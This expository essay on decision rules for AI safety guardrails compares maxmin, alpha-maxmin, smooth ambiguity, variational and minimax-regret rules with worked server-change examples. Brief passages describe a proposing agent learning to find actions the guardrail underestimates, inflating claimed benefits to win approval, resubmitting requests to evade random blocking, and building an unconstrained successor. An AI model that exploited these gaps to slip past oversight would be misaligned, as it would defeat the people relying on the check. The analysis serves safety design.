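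Even so, the mentor does answer the objection that pessimism leaves an agent unable to act. A pessimistic agent avoids harmless new actions as well as disastrous ones, since there is also a twin in which the first use of a new tool ends all reward. But once the mentor uses the tool and some reward still arrives, that twin is refuted and the agent can use the tool too. Cohen and Hutter conclude that pessimism need not stop an agent from pursuing reward effectively. They also show that the agent can improve on its mentor. For example, if a mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin and one yields twice the reward, the agent comes to pick the better one more than half the time.

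A review option doesn't by itself give a guardrail this benefit. In the server example, review is scored like any other action, and its value under M3 is −4, so maxmin rules out both reviewing and allowing. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't apply the worst-case test to deferral. A designer who wants the same effect has to make review the fallback when the worst-case scores are poor. That means trusting the reviewer, because the theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing E.

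Review may also give the guardrail less evidence than it seems to. A good reviewer prevents most harm, so under M3 a reviewed change goes wrong only 1% of the time. Ten harmless reviewed changes would lower M3's weight from 10% to about 9%, whereas ten harmless unreviewed changes would lower it to about 1%. The guardrail learns quickly from reviewed changes only if reviewers report what they found, such as whether any critical service depended on the old version.

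### One model against all the rest

The guardrail blocks the change because of M3 when M3's weight is 0.1, and it would do the same at 0.01 as long as M3 stays in the set. At a weight of 0.01, review is worth 5.70 on average, and M3 contributes −0.04 to that average. The guardrail gives up nearly all of the benefit to avoid a very small expected loss. The problem is worse with a model that predicts certain harm, which lowers the value of allowing to −990. With that model in the set, the guardrail allows no task worth less than 1,000 without review, even if the model's weight is one in a billion.

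Bayesian critics add that maxmin is not cautious in the ordinary sense, because it guards against picking the wrong model but accepts any risk within the worst one if the expected value is higher. Suppose an agent can run either of two clean-up scripts. Under the bad model, script A has a 99% chance of losing 10 and a 1% chance of gaining 1,100, for an expected value of 1.1, while script B is worth a sure 1. Under the good model, A is worth 2 and B is worth 10. Maxmin picks A because 1.1 is more than 1. If the bad model is right, A will almost certainly lose 10, and if the good model is right, A is worth 8 less than B.

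On this view, caution belongs in the values assigned to outcomes. If someone thinks averaging allows too much risk of harm, they probably haven't given harm a negative enough value. With harm at −10,000 instead of −1,000, averaging gives −226 for allowing the server change, −5.8 for review and 0 for blocking, so it selects blocking, as maxmin did.

Raising the penalty for harm also makes the guardrail stricter about all risks, including well-measured ones. Suppose every model gives another change the same well-measured harm probability of 0.002. With harm at −1,000, both averaging and maxmin allow the change, at a value of 8. With harm at −10,000, allowing it is worth −10, so it goes for review. Maxmin adds caution only where the models disagree, which suits someone who prefers Ellsberg's first urn.

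Critics answer that it is a mistake to want this. Ambiguity is a limit on what the guardrail knows, so disagreement between two models doesn't make the server more fragile. Maxmin acts as if an opponent always picks the worst model, no matter how often outcomes turn out to be harmless. A Bayesian also becomes defensive, but only when there is evidence of an opponent.

The agent that proposes actions to a guardrail could plausibly be its opponent. If training rewarded the agent for getting actions approved, it may have learned to find those whose harm the guardrail's average underestimates. The critics accept worst-case thinking in such cases. They also allow that it can be a useful habit for people who are overconfident and whose numerical values are rough guesses, as a figure of −1,000 for harm certainly is.

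Heal and Millner reject the criticism's assumption that Savage's axioms define rationality in every setting. They compare Savage's axioms to Euclid's. Scholars treated the parallel postulate as beyond doubt for two thousand years, until geometries without it turned out to be consistent and useful. In their view, people should judge axioms by what they imply in combination, and Savage's imply acting on knowledge that nobody has. They accept that reasonable people can disagree about this. The comparison shows that other systems are possible, but it doesn't justify a guardrail that rejects a useful action because of a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

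A more practical reply is to attach a penalty to each model, so that an implausible model determines an action's score only if it predicts a very bad result. The guardrail adds each model's penalty to the action's expected value under that model, and the lowest total is the action's score. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced these variational preferences in 2006, and Xia (2020) describes them in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*. With no penalty for models on the list and an infinite one for all others, the rule is maxmin. The protective belt of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues penalised unlisted distributions, but a designer can penalise a listed model in the same way. If M3 carries a penalty of 10 and the others none, review scores 5.5, blocking scores 0 and allowing scores −180, so the guardrail chooses review.

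The penalty makes the verdict depend on the size of the stakes. If every value in the example were ten times larger and the penalty stayed at 10, review under M3 would be worth −40 + 10 = −30, and the guardrail would block. Variational preferences allow this because they replace certainty independence with a weaker axiom. Being stricter when more is at stake seems sensible, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty.

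Neither this reply nor a set cutoff fully answers the objection. Both prevent an extreme model from determining the decision by judging how plausible it is, which is what the critics wanted. Maxmin is defensible when the designer can explain why each model is on the list and would take any of them seriously on its own. If a computer generates thousands of models and the list includes whatever fits the data, the objection seems decisive.

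### Adding the best model

In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise for choices where the evidence is too thin to give probabilities. He scored each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. Alpha-maxmin applies the same idea to the expected values that different models give:

score of action a = alpha × (lowest expected value) + (1 − alpha) × (highest expected value)

To apply alpha-maxmin, the guardrail needs only the set of models and a value for alpha. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses this rule because smooth ambiguity would require a prior over the models and variational preferences would require a penalty.

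In the server example, allowing scores 9 − 199 × alpha, review scores 5.95 − 9.95 × alpha and blocking scores 0.

| Alpha | Allow | Review | Block | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5.95 | 0 | allow |
| 0.01 | 7.01 | 5.85 | 0 | allow |
| 0.1 | −10.9 | 4.96 | 0 | review |
| 0.5 | −90.5 | 0.98 | 0 | review |
| 0.7 | −130.3 | −1.02 | 0 | block |
| 1 | −190 | −4 | 0 | block |

The guardrail allows the change while alpha is below about 0.016, reviews it up to about 0.60 and blocks it above that.

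Xia interprets the rule as a game between two selves. A cautious self picks the worst model, a hopeful self picks the best, and the decision-maker evaluates the action under a blend of the two models. For the server, the blended harm probability is alpha × 0.2 + (1 − alpha) × 0.001. The limits that separated allowing, review and blocking under maxmin were 0.0042 and 0.12. The blended probability reaches the first when alpha is 0.016 and the second when alpha is 0.60.

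In this example, alpha-maxmin gives the same result as averaging with a weight of alpha on M3, 1 − alpha on M1 and zero on M2. This is because M3 is the worst model and M1 the best for both allowing and review, while blocking has the same value under all three. The averaged harm probability of 0.0236 corresponds to an alpha of about 0.11. The two rules differ only when the worst or best model varies between actions, because then no single set of weights reproduces all the scores.

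### Why the models in between drop out

M2 has a weight of 0.3 in the example but doesn't affect the alpha-maxmin scores. If new evidence raised its harm probability from 0.01 to 0.19, the average value of allowing the change would fall from −13.6 to −67.6, and that of review from 4.82 to 2.12, but every score in the table above would stay the same.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version of Hurwicz's proof that only an option's worst and best values count. The proof starts from four mild-looking conditions on how a person ranks options. First, the ranking is transitive, and every option ranks equal to itself. Second, an option that is at least as good as another in every possible world ranks at least as high. Third, swapping which worlds have which values doesn't change the ranking. Fourth, if each of two options is equally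 good in both of two worlds, merging those worlds doesn't change how the options rank.

With three worlds, an option can be written as its three values. Merging the first two worlds turns (0, 0, 10) into (0, 10) and (10, 10, 0) into (10, 0). These differ only by a swap, so they rank equal. Therefore (0, 0, 10) ranks equal to (10, 10, 0), and so to its reordering (0, 10, 10). An option such as (0, 7, 10) is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) and no better than (0, 10, 10), so it ranks equal to both, and its middle value doesn't affect its rank.

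The argument depends mostly on the condition about swapping, which a guardrail's designer has reason to doubt. It fits when no world seems more probable than any other, but a designer with even a rough idea that M1 is more plausible than M3 would not want to swap their values. The condition about merging is more appealing here, because dividing M3 into ten versions does not change the score as long as the versions are in the set. The division could, however, push M3 out of the set under the cutoff kappa.

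The essay also points out that the conditions come very close to contradicting each other. Most people would say that (0, 10, 10) is strictly better than (0, 0, 10), since it is never worse and sometimes better. Requiring this makes the conditions inconsistent. A guardrail can avoid the problem by eliminating dominated actions first, but only when the dominance is exact. Suppose a second review procedure is worth 6.00 under M1, −3 under M2 and −4 under M3, while the original is worth 5.95, 5.5 and −4. Neither dominates the other, and alpha-maxmin ranks the second higher at every alpha below 1. Yet the second is only 0.05 better under M1 and is 8.5 worse under M2, which the designer thinks has a 30% chance of being right.

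### Telling alpha from the size of the set

A cautious attitude and a wide set of models can produce exactly the same choices, so a designer may not be able to learn alpha by recording how experienced engineers decide and choosing the value that fits.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Ever since Ellsberg*. They reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices about how to divide tokens among three accounts, only one of which would pay. One account had a known one-third chance of paying, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion. Someone with an alpha of 3/4 who considers every possible proportion would evaluate a division by putting weight 1/2 on the smaller of the two uncertain payoffs, 1/3 on the known account's payoff and 1/6 on the larger uncertain payoff. A pure maxmin decision-maker who thinks each uncertain account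 has a chance between 1/6 and 1/2 of paying would use the same weights, so the two would always make the same choices. Hartmann (2021) calls this a "multiplicity of representation" inherent in the model.

The ambiguity causes trouble when the guardrail has to judge a new case. Suppose an engineer treats the server change as if its harm probability were about 0.1. The engineer could be using an alpha of 0.5 over M1, M2 and M3, or an alpha of 1 with a private worst-case estimate of 0.1. If the credible estimates for another change range from 0.001 to 0.15, a guardrail with an alpha of 0.5 uses a harm probability of 0.0755 and asks for a review, while one with an alpha of 1 uses 0.15 and blocks the change.

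Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, try to separate the ambiguity a person perceives from the person's attitude to it. They represent the perceived ambiguity as a set of probabilities, derived from the part of the person's preferences that ambiguity doesn't affect, and represent the attitude separately. Alpha-maxmin is a special case. But Eichberger, Grant and colleagues, in *The α-MEU model*, show that with finitely many states, the axioms for that special case hold only if alpha is 0 or 1. Those axioms therefore don't support an intermediate alpha in a guardrail with a finite list of possible states.

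Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, solve the problem by using two rankings for each person. One contains the choices the person would make if forced to, and the other contains only the comparisons the person considers uncontroversial, where one act is better under every model in the set. The uncontroversial comparisons determine the set, and the forced choices then determine alpha. A designer could imitate this by asking engineers which action they would take and whether they think the answer is obvious.

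### Choosing alpha for a safety check

People's own alphas offer little guidance. Dembo and colleagues found that the best-fitting values cluster just above one half, which in their experiment means mild ambiguity aversion. One half is neutral there because the two uncertain accounts are interchangeable. The server models aren't interchangeable, and averaging them corresponds to an alpha of 0.11, so an alpha of one half is much more cautious than averaging. The alpha model also explained the choices of only 42.9% of the participants better than a model with fixed probabilities did, while the fixed-probability model did better for 44.8%.

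A more direct method is to collect verdicts on test cases where the set is written down. If the engineers agree that the server change should go for review, alpha lies between about 0.016 and 0.60. If they would also block a change whose estimates range from 0.001 to 0.5, alpha must be above about 0.24. Some combinations of verdicts fit no alpha. For example, the rule cannot send the server change for review and also block a change whose estimates range from 0.001 to 0.15, because blocking that change requires an alpha of about 0.80. Engineers who insist on both verdicts are using information that the lowest and highest estimates leave out.

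It is harder to decide whether a safety check should give any weight to its most optimistic model. The argument for doing so is that maxmin blocks too much, and an alpha of 0.5 allows the review that was blocked because of M3. In a threshold test, though, the most optimistic model's harm probability is usually close to zero, so the blended estimate is roughly alpha times the highest one. With alpha at 0.5 and C at 0.05, the guardrail rejects an action when its highest estimate passes about 0.1. A designer could get the same result by keeping the plain veto and doubling C, which is easier to explain to whoever has to approve it.

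When the guardrail chooses from a menu of actions, the most optimistic model has more influence, and much of that influence is unwelcome. With alpha at 0.5, an action worth −190 under M3 beats review if any credible model values it above about 192. An agent that wants its plan approved therefore has an incentive to describe the possible benefits as favorably as it can. Errors in choosing which models to include also matter more. If blocking is worth 0 under every model, adding a mistaken model to a maxmin guardrail can only make it block more often, whereas adding an overly optimistic one to an alpha-maxmin guardrail can get a blocked action approved.

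Low values of alpha also remove the preference for hedging. Each route in the data-centre example scores 10 − 20 × alpha, and the coin flip between them scores 0. With alpha below one half, committing to either route therefore scores higher than the coin flip. For a check meant to prevent serious harm, a veto with a carefully chosen limit, or a penalty on the least plausible models, seems a better way to reduce excessive caution than giving weight to the best case.

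## Averaging over models with extra weight on the bad ones

Averaging uses the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as given, and maxmin ignores them. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposes a rule between the two. The guardrail passes each model's expected value through a concave function phi, which rises less and less steeply, and then averages the results using the same weights. A loss under one model therefore lowers the score by more than an equal gain under an equally weighted model raises it.

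score of action a = the sum over models m of w_m × phi(E_m[u(a)])

The formula has two layers of probability. The probabilities within each model describe how likely harm is if that model is right, and they determine the expected value E_m[u(a)]. The weight w_m is the probability that the model is right. Ordinary averaging multiplies the two layers, so a 10% weight on a model with a 20% chance of harm counts the same as a plain 2% chance. Applying a curved phi to each model's expected value before averaging makes these two cases count differently.

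This lets a designer set the attitude to ambiguity separately from the attitude to risk. In the earlier example, one action has a well-measured 2% chance of harm, and the other has a 0.1% chance under one model and a 20% chance under another, averaging 2%. Both are worth −10 on average. The first is worth −10 under every model, so there is no disagreement for phi to penalize. The second is worth 9 under one model and −190 under the other, so any strictly concave phi ranks it lower.

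The working-paper version, *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002), derives phi from two kinds of bet. A person's choices among lotteries with known odds reveal the utility function u. Choices among bets on which model is right, such as a bet that a certain expert is the best informed, reveal the weights and a second utility function v. A consistency axiom links the two kinds of bet, and phi is the function that turns u into v. Phi is concave when the person is more cautious in betting on models than in betting on known odds. A 20% guess that an expert is right may deserve more caution than a 20% chance in a fair lottery.

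If phi is a straight line, the rule is averaging. Klibanoff and colleagues also prove that as phi becomes more curved, the ranking of actions approaches that of maxmin over the models with positive weight. A guardrail that applies no cutoff to its posterior therefore approaches maxmin over every theory it has not ruled out completely.

### The server example

The usual choice is phi(x) = −exp(−lambda × x), where a larger lambda means more aversion to ambiguity. (The lambda of the protective belt worked the other way round.) Converting the result back into units of value makes it easier to read:

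score = −(1/lambda) × ln(the sum over models m of w_m × exp(−lambda × E_m[u(a)]))

| Lambda | Allow | Review | Block | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (averaging) | −13.6 | 4.82 | 0 | review |
| 0.01 | −41.7 | 4.78 | 0 | review |
| 0.1 | −167.0 | 4.26 | 0 | review |
| 0.3 | −182.3 | 2.38 | 0 | review |
| 0.5 | −185.4 | 0.47 | 0 | review |
| 1 | −187.7 | −1.70 | 0 | block |
| very large (maxmin) | −190 | −4 | 0 | block |

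The guardrail sends the change for review when lambda is below about 0.57 and blocks it when lambda is higher. It never allows the change, because review is already the better choice under plain averaging.

When lambda reaches 0.1, allowing is already close to its worst value, while review has barely changed. How far each value falls depends on lambda multiplied by the spread of the action's values. That spread is 199 for allowing and about 10 for review.

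For the same reason, lambda depends on the units of value. If we recorded every value in the example in a unit a tenth as large, review would be worth 59.5, 55 and −40, and the guardrail would switch to blocking at a lambda of 0.057. The decision problem is the same, so lambda has to shrink tenfold to give the same verdict. The arithmetic is identical if the stakes really are ten times larger. If a designer chooses a lambda of 0.3 on a test server and then installs the guardrail on a production server, where the task, the review and the harm all count for ten times as much, the guardrail will block what it used to send for review. Alpha has no units, so an alpha-maxmin guardrail would give the same verdict on both servers.

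### Weights that nobody trusts

The rule depends on the posterior weights, and distrust of those weights was the main reason for abandoning averaging. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* offers a reply, at least for the exponential phi. The score above also solves a different problem, in which an imaginary opponent may replace the weights with worse ones but incurs a penalty equal to the relative entropy between the new weights and the old, divided by lambda. On this reading, the weights are a starting point and lambda sets how much to distrust them.

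With lambda at 0.3, the opponent's best move against review is to raise M3's weight from 0.1 to 0.68. The average value of review falls to −0.84, and the penalty adds back 3.22, which gives the 2.38 in the table. Against allowing, the opponent moves almost all the weight to M3. Heal and Millner derive similar adjusted weights for a general phi and point out that these weights depend on the action, so no single set of them can replace the rule.

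How well this protects against bad weights depends on where the error falls. If M3's weight should have been 1% instead of 10%, the guardrail should switch to blocking at a lambda of 1.15 instead of 0.57, so a tenfold error in the weight only roughly doubles the critical lambda. But with lambda fixed at 0.5, the guardrail reviews the change when M3's weight is below about 13% and blocks it above that, so a designer who can't justify choosing 10% over 15% is no better off than before. The opponent also can't give weight to a model that started with none.

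At the other extreme, a tiny weight can have far too much influence. Suppose every serious model predicts that a task worth 10 is harmless, and one stray model, with a weight of one in a billion, predicts that it will certainly cause harm. Averaging ignores the stray model. With lambda at 0.3, the guardrail sends the task for review, and at 0.5 it blocks the task, because the exponential grows so fast that a loss of 990 overwhelms the tiny weight. The guardrail allows the task only if lambda is below about 0.018, and at that level its score for reviewing the server change is almost the same as under averaging. A smooth rule therefore still needs a set cutoff, or another way to remove stray models, whenever possible losses are large.

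### Epstein's urns

The best-known criticism of the rule concerns what phi and the weights mean. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, imagined two urns of three balls each. In the first urn, one ball is red and the other two are blue or green, depending on a draw from the second urn. The second urn has one ball labelled r and two labelled b or g in an unknown proportion. If r is drawn, the first urn has one blue ball and one green ball besides the red one; if b is drawn, both are blue, and if g is drawn, both are green.

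Ambiguity-averse people prefer to bet on red, whose chance is known to be one third, over blue. They should likewise prefer to bet on the label r over b, if anything more strongly, since they know less about the labels. But the original axioms treat bets on which mix is right as ordinary bets with fixed probabilities, which rules out this pattern for the labels. The coloured urn's mix corresponds to a guardrail's world model, so the axioms treat the probabilities of world models as fixed, although these are the probabilities a designer trusts least.

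Epstein then supposed that the person learns more about the labels, for instance that the 90 balls include at least 20 of each doubtful kind. A bet on blue should now look better. By symmetry the weights on b and g stay equal, so they can't explain the improvement, and phi has to change. Phi then isn't a fixed trait of the person, so nobody can measure it in one setting and use it in another.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, answered that Epstein had described the situation too coarsely. Their version puts six balls in the label urn, two of them r, and treats each of its five possible make-ups as a separate model. A bet on r then has a one-third chance of winning under every model, while the chance ranges from 0 to two thirds for a bet on b and from one ninth to five ninths for a bet on blue. With symmetric weights, a concave phi gives every preference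 Epstein asked for, including the stronger one for labels. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the two most extreme make-ups, which changes the weights but not phi.

Epstein had anticipated this move and objected that no behaviour could refute the axiom about bets on models if the theorist may always enlarge the description. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that the description must include whatever information the person has, and that this requirement does not depend on how the person then chooses. The reply succeeds for urns, because everyone can list what an urn might contain, but a guardrail's designer has no such list and has to invent the models to be weighted.

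Another of Epstein's arguments also applies to the server. Suppose an audit found that exactly 60%, 30% and 10% of a company's servers match M1, M2 and M3, and this server was picked at random from them. The weights are now known frequencies, so no ambiguity remains, yet with lambda at 1 the rule still blocks the change. Epstein calls this kind of behaviour a mistake in handling known probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues would say that the audit leaves a single model, with a harm probability of 0.0236. Review then scores 4.82 at any lambda, and the guardrail chooses it. They are right that this fixes the problem, but a designer must then separate weights that are frequencies from weights that are guesses before applying phi. Plain averaging doesn't need this step because it gives the same answer for both.

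The two sides also disagree about hedging. Epstein describes two urns of red and blue balls, filled independently, and argues that an ambiguity-averse person gains nothing by flipping a coin to decide which urn to bet on. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the coin flip halves the person's exposure to each urn, much as an investor spreads money over unrelated shares. They cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, which found that ambiguity-averse people value the coin flip.

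Suppose a guardrail is choosing between two unfamiliar backup services, each worth 10 if it is sound and −10 if it is not. Each has an even chance of being sound, independent of the other. With lambda at 0.1, the smooth rule scores either service alone at −4.3 and a coin flip between them at −2.4. Maxmin scores all three options at −10, because both services might be unsound. The smooth rule does better here, but only if the services really are independent, because the coin flip is no hedge if they share a hidden fault.

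Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, have since given the rule a foundation that uses only choices among ordinary acts, whose results may include lotteries with known odds, instead of bets on which model is right. They study the special case where the person believes that data could eventually reveal the true model. M1, M2 and M3 fit that case because enough server changes would distinguish them. While the recording system works, two theories that disagree only about whether harm means actual or recorded harm do not fit it.

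### Picking a phi

None of these arguments establishes how much extra weight the bad models should get. Epstein objects that the rule requires both a distribution over models and a phi, while maxmin requires only a set of models. He also rejects the practice, common in finance, of estimating phi from urn experiments and applying it to asset markets. Klibanoff and colleagues defend the practice in principle, but even if they are right, an attitude measured on bets of a few dollars is little help in deciding how cautious a guardrail should be on a production server.

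The shape of phi matters as well as its strength. Klibanoff and colleagues give an example with phi(x) = ln(x) in which adding the same prize to two bets reverses the choice between them. Bet A wins a prize of 1 with an 18% chance under both of two equally weighted models, and bet B wins it with a 10% chance under one and 30% under the other. Under this phi, A is the better bet, although B's average chance is 20%. If both bets also carry an extra prize of 100 on a separate event with a known 50% chance, B becomes the better bet, because the logarithm is nearly straight at higher values. Apart from a straight line, an exponential phi is the only shape for which adding the same amount to every value leaves all choices unchanged. It also accepts negative values, which are common for a guardrail and which the logarithm does not accept.

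That is a fair argument for the exponential, but it assumes the designer wants the guardrail's caution to stay constant, which might not be true. A designer can choose lambda, like alpha, using verdicts on test cases. If engineers would send the server change for review but would block it if M3's harm probability were 0.3, lambda lies between about 0.22 and 0.57. This range holds only for the units and stakes of those cases.

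### Caution from a loss never yet seen

An agent that averages over its models in the ordinary way can also be cautious, if those models allow for a disaster much worse than anything it has observed. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an idealised reinforcement learner this way. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its models include worlds in which the reward can drop to −L, for some large L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent considers −L unlikely in familiar situations. But in a new kind of situation, some of its models still predict −L from then on, so the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

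At each step the agent estimates the value of its best plan and, as in Cohen and Hutter's design, hands control to a trusted mentor if that value is −1 or less. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, the plan is worth at most 1 − (L + 1) × q. With L at one million, the agent hands over control even if q is only about two in a million. It also follows a mentor at random times to learn, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

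The safety result concerns any event E that a computer program can recognise. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own plans never bring about E until a mentor has done so. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's earlier bound, this one has no probability of failure. A larger L can require more than one precedent. If L is 100 times the minimum, mentors must cause E nine times before the agent can.

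Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps. The expected number of safety handovers is finite, but its bound grows with L. With L at one million, a prior weight of one in a million on the true world, and a discount factor of 0.99 (each reward counts 1% less for every step of delay), the bound is about 1.4 billion handovers. The actual number could be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

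The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that its rewards are never negative. The safety result is only useful if the mentors never cause E and L is large enough for the events that matter. Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the required L, and nobody has worked out C for a practical system. The agent is not computable, so any real version would be an approximation. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They acknowledge that the agent avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, and that it might build a successor without the same constraints that a mentor who takes over afterwards may be unable to stop.

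A designer could apply the idea to a guardrail by adding a model in which an unprecedented action loses 1,000,000. With a weight of one in ten thousand, that model lowers the action's average value by 100, enough to send almost any new action to a person. As safe precedents accumulate under supervision, the model's weight falls and the guardrail becomes less strict. Well-measured risks keep their ordinary penalty, whereas a general increase in the penalty for harm would have raised it. Instead of choosing a phi, the designer has to decide how large the unseen loss is and what counts as unprecedented.

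## Minimising the largest regret

Maxmin and the smooth rule score each action by its own values alone. Minimax regret compares it with the best action the guardrail could have taken under each model:

regret of action a under model m = (the highest E_m[u(b)] of any action b on the menu) − E_m[u(a)]

The guardrail calculates every action's regret under each credible model and picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. It doesn't use the posterior weights. In the server example, the best available values are 9 under M1, 5.5 under M2 and 0 under M3.

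| | Regret under M1 | Regret under M2 | Regret under M3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 5.5 | 190 | 190 |
| Review | 3.05 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Block | 9 | 5.5 | 0 | 9 |

The guardrail sends the change for review under this rule, whereas it blocked the change under maxmin. Blocking carries no penalty under maxmin because it is worth 0 in every model. Regret also counts the benefit the guardrail gives up, so blocking has a regret of 9 if M1 is right and the change would almost certainly have been harmless.

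The verdicts differ because the example sets the penalty for harm at 1,000. With everything else unchanged, blocking ranks above review under maxmin once the penalty exceeds 600, under minimax regret once it exceeds about 1,455, and under averaging once it exceeds about 5,085.

### Savage's reading of Wald

Savage set out the rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's book. He took the "loss" in Wald's rule to mean the shortfall from the best available action, but Wald had meant negative income, and on that reading the rule is maxmin. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) says he credited Wald with the idea until Wald disavowed it. The two readings agree when the best action is worth 0 in every case, and Wald regarded such problems as typical. Savage disliked the word "regret" because he found it too emotional and likely to suggest that people always learn what they missed.

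He considered Wald's version "utterly untenable" for statistics because it can make evidence useless. His example is a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it is worth −1, and using it is worth 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Suppose a free test passes every sound ladder and 5% of defective ones. If the ladder is defective, following the test is worth −1.45 on average, so maxmin still favours replacing the ladder for a sure −1. Minimising the largest regret favours following the test, because its largest regret is only 0.45, compared with 2 for replacing the ladder.

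Maxmin can also depend on losses that the decision doesn't affect. A fourth model might be identical to M1 except that an unrelated disk failure causes a loss of 500 whatever the guardrail does. With this model added, the worst values become −491 for allowing the change, −494.05 for review and −500 for blocking, so a maxmin guardrail allows the change despite M3. Regrets under the new model are the same as under M1, so minimax regret still chooses review. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give maxmin's dependence on irrelevant losses as a main reason for planners to prefer regret. They also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was slightly lower under minimax regret (0.329) than under maxmin (0.343).

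Savage did not think a general defence of the rule was possible. Someone following it would flip a coin to choose a side of an even bet on whether American cars would stop using internal combustion engines by 1970, although nearly everybody thought one side was much better. He found the rule most acceptable when its largest regret is small compared with what other serious options might lose. The server example meets this condition, since the rule's largest regret is 4, compared with a possible loss of 190.

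### What the axioms give up

*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) and *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) derive the rule from conditions on a person's choices. Hayashi's axioms allow a person to anticipate regret and also judge some states more likely than others, and minimax regret over a set of priors is a special case. In a separate article on statistical decisions, Stoye (2011) considers someone who has several models of the world but no probabilities for them. A guardrail is in the same position when the weights on its world models aren't trusted.

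*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) restates Stoye's conditions in a form that allows a comparison with maxmin. Both maxmin and minimax regret rank the options on a given menu completely and consistently, respect dominance and favour hedging. They differ in what can change the order of two options. Adding another option to the menu can change the order under minimax regret, but never under maxmin. Mixing both options with a third can reverse their order under maxmin, whereas under minimax regret the order never changes if every option on the menu is mixed with the same one.

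The two backups from the maxmin example show how this rule differs from maxmin. The network backup is worth 6 under J and 0 under K, while the local one is worth 2 under both. Their largest regrets are 2 and 4, so the network backup ranks first. Mixing each backup equally with an option worth 0 under J and 6 under K halves those regrets to 1 and 2, so the ranking stays the same, whereas the same mixture reversed the ranking under maxmin.

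Stoye's axioms limit how the menu can affect the guardrail's choice. If every option has a sure result, adding another sure option changes nothing unless the guardrail chooses the new one. The same holds for adding an option that one existing option matches or beats under every model.

### Whether a guardrail should flip a coin

Randomising can lower the largest regret. If the guardrail blocks the server change with probability q and otherwise sends it for review, its expected regret is 3.05 + 5.95q under M1, 5.5q under M2 and 4 − 4q under M3. The largest of these is lowest when q is about 0.095, where it is about 3.6, compared with 4 for always choosing review.

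An averaging guardrail gains nothing from mixing options because, as Savage points out, a weighted mean can't exceed its largest term. Under the original weights, the mix is worth 4.36, less than the 4.82 for review alone.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain the mix by describing the choice as a game. Nature picks weights for the models to make the guardrail's regret as large as possible, and the guardrail picks its mix to keep the regret small. At the equilibrium, the guardrail acts like an averager that uses Nature's weights, which for the server are about 40% on M1, nothing on M2 and 60% on M3. A designer can ask whether those weights would be reasonable beliefs to act on. They give M3 six times its posterior weight, which is hard to defend to anyone who thinks the posterior weights are informative.

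The lower figure also applies only before the random draw. Afterwards, the largest regret is 4 if the guardrail reviewed the change and 9 if it blocked it. An agent that can resubmit a blocked request can also avoid most of the random blocking, since two attempts reach a reviewer 99% of the time. Two identical requests may get different verdicts, which makes the guardrail harder to audit and to explain to the person whose task it blocked. A reduction of 0.4 doesn't seem worth these problems.

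### An option that is never chosen

Suppose a fourth action becomes available, an emergency rebuild of every service that might depend on the old Python version. It is worth −50 under M1 and M2, where the rebuild is wasted, and 8 under M3.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 5.5 | 198 | 198 |
| Review | 3.05 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Block | 9 | 5.5 | 8 | 9 |
| Rebuild | 59 | 55.5 | 0 | 59 |

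The guardrail never chooses the rebuild, whose largest regret is 59. But adding it raises the best value under M3 from 0 to 8, which raises review's largest regret from 4 to 12. Blocking's largest regret stays at 9, so the guardrail now blocks the change, even though the server, the reviewer and the evidence are the same. Any added option worth more than 5 under M3 would make review lose to blocking.

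Maxmin does not have this problem. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that adding or removing actions never changes how maxmin ranks the others. Averaging and the smooth rule also avoid the problem, because they score each action separately.

Savage suggested in the rule's defence that it suits a group whose members hold different opinions, since it limits how much any one of them must give up. A new option that one member strongly favours can reasonably change the group's compromise. If M1, M2 and M3 each had a supporter on the committee that Bengio and colleagues imagined, M3's supporter would have more to complain about once the rebuild became possible. This defence is reasonable for committees with conflicting interests, but it's less convincing for a guardrail, because its models disagree about the facts and have no interests of their own.

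Changing the definition of regret can have a similar effect. Halpern and Leung measure regret separately in each state of the world and then average it under each model. For the server, this means comparing every action with an imaginary option that allows the change only when it will do no harm. That option is worth 9.99, 9.9 and 8 under the three models. The largest regret is again 12 for review and is 9.99 for blocking, so the guardrail blocks the change. Savage compares actions with the best one for somebody who knows which model is right but can't foresee the outcome, as do Lim and Park. That seems fairer, since no real guardrail could know in advance whether this particular change will go wrong.

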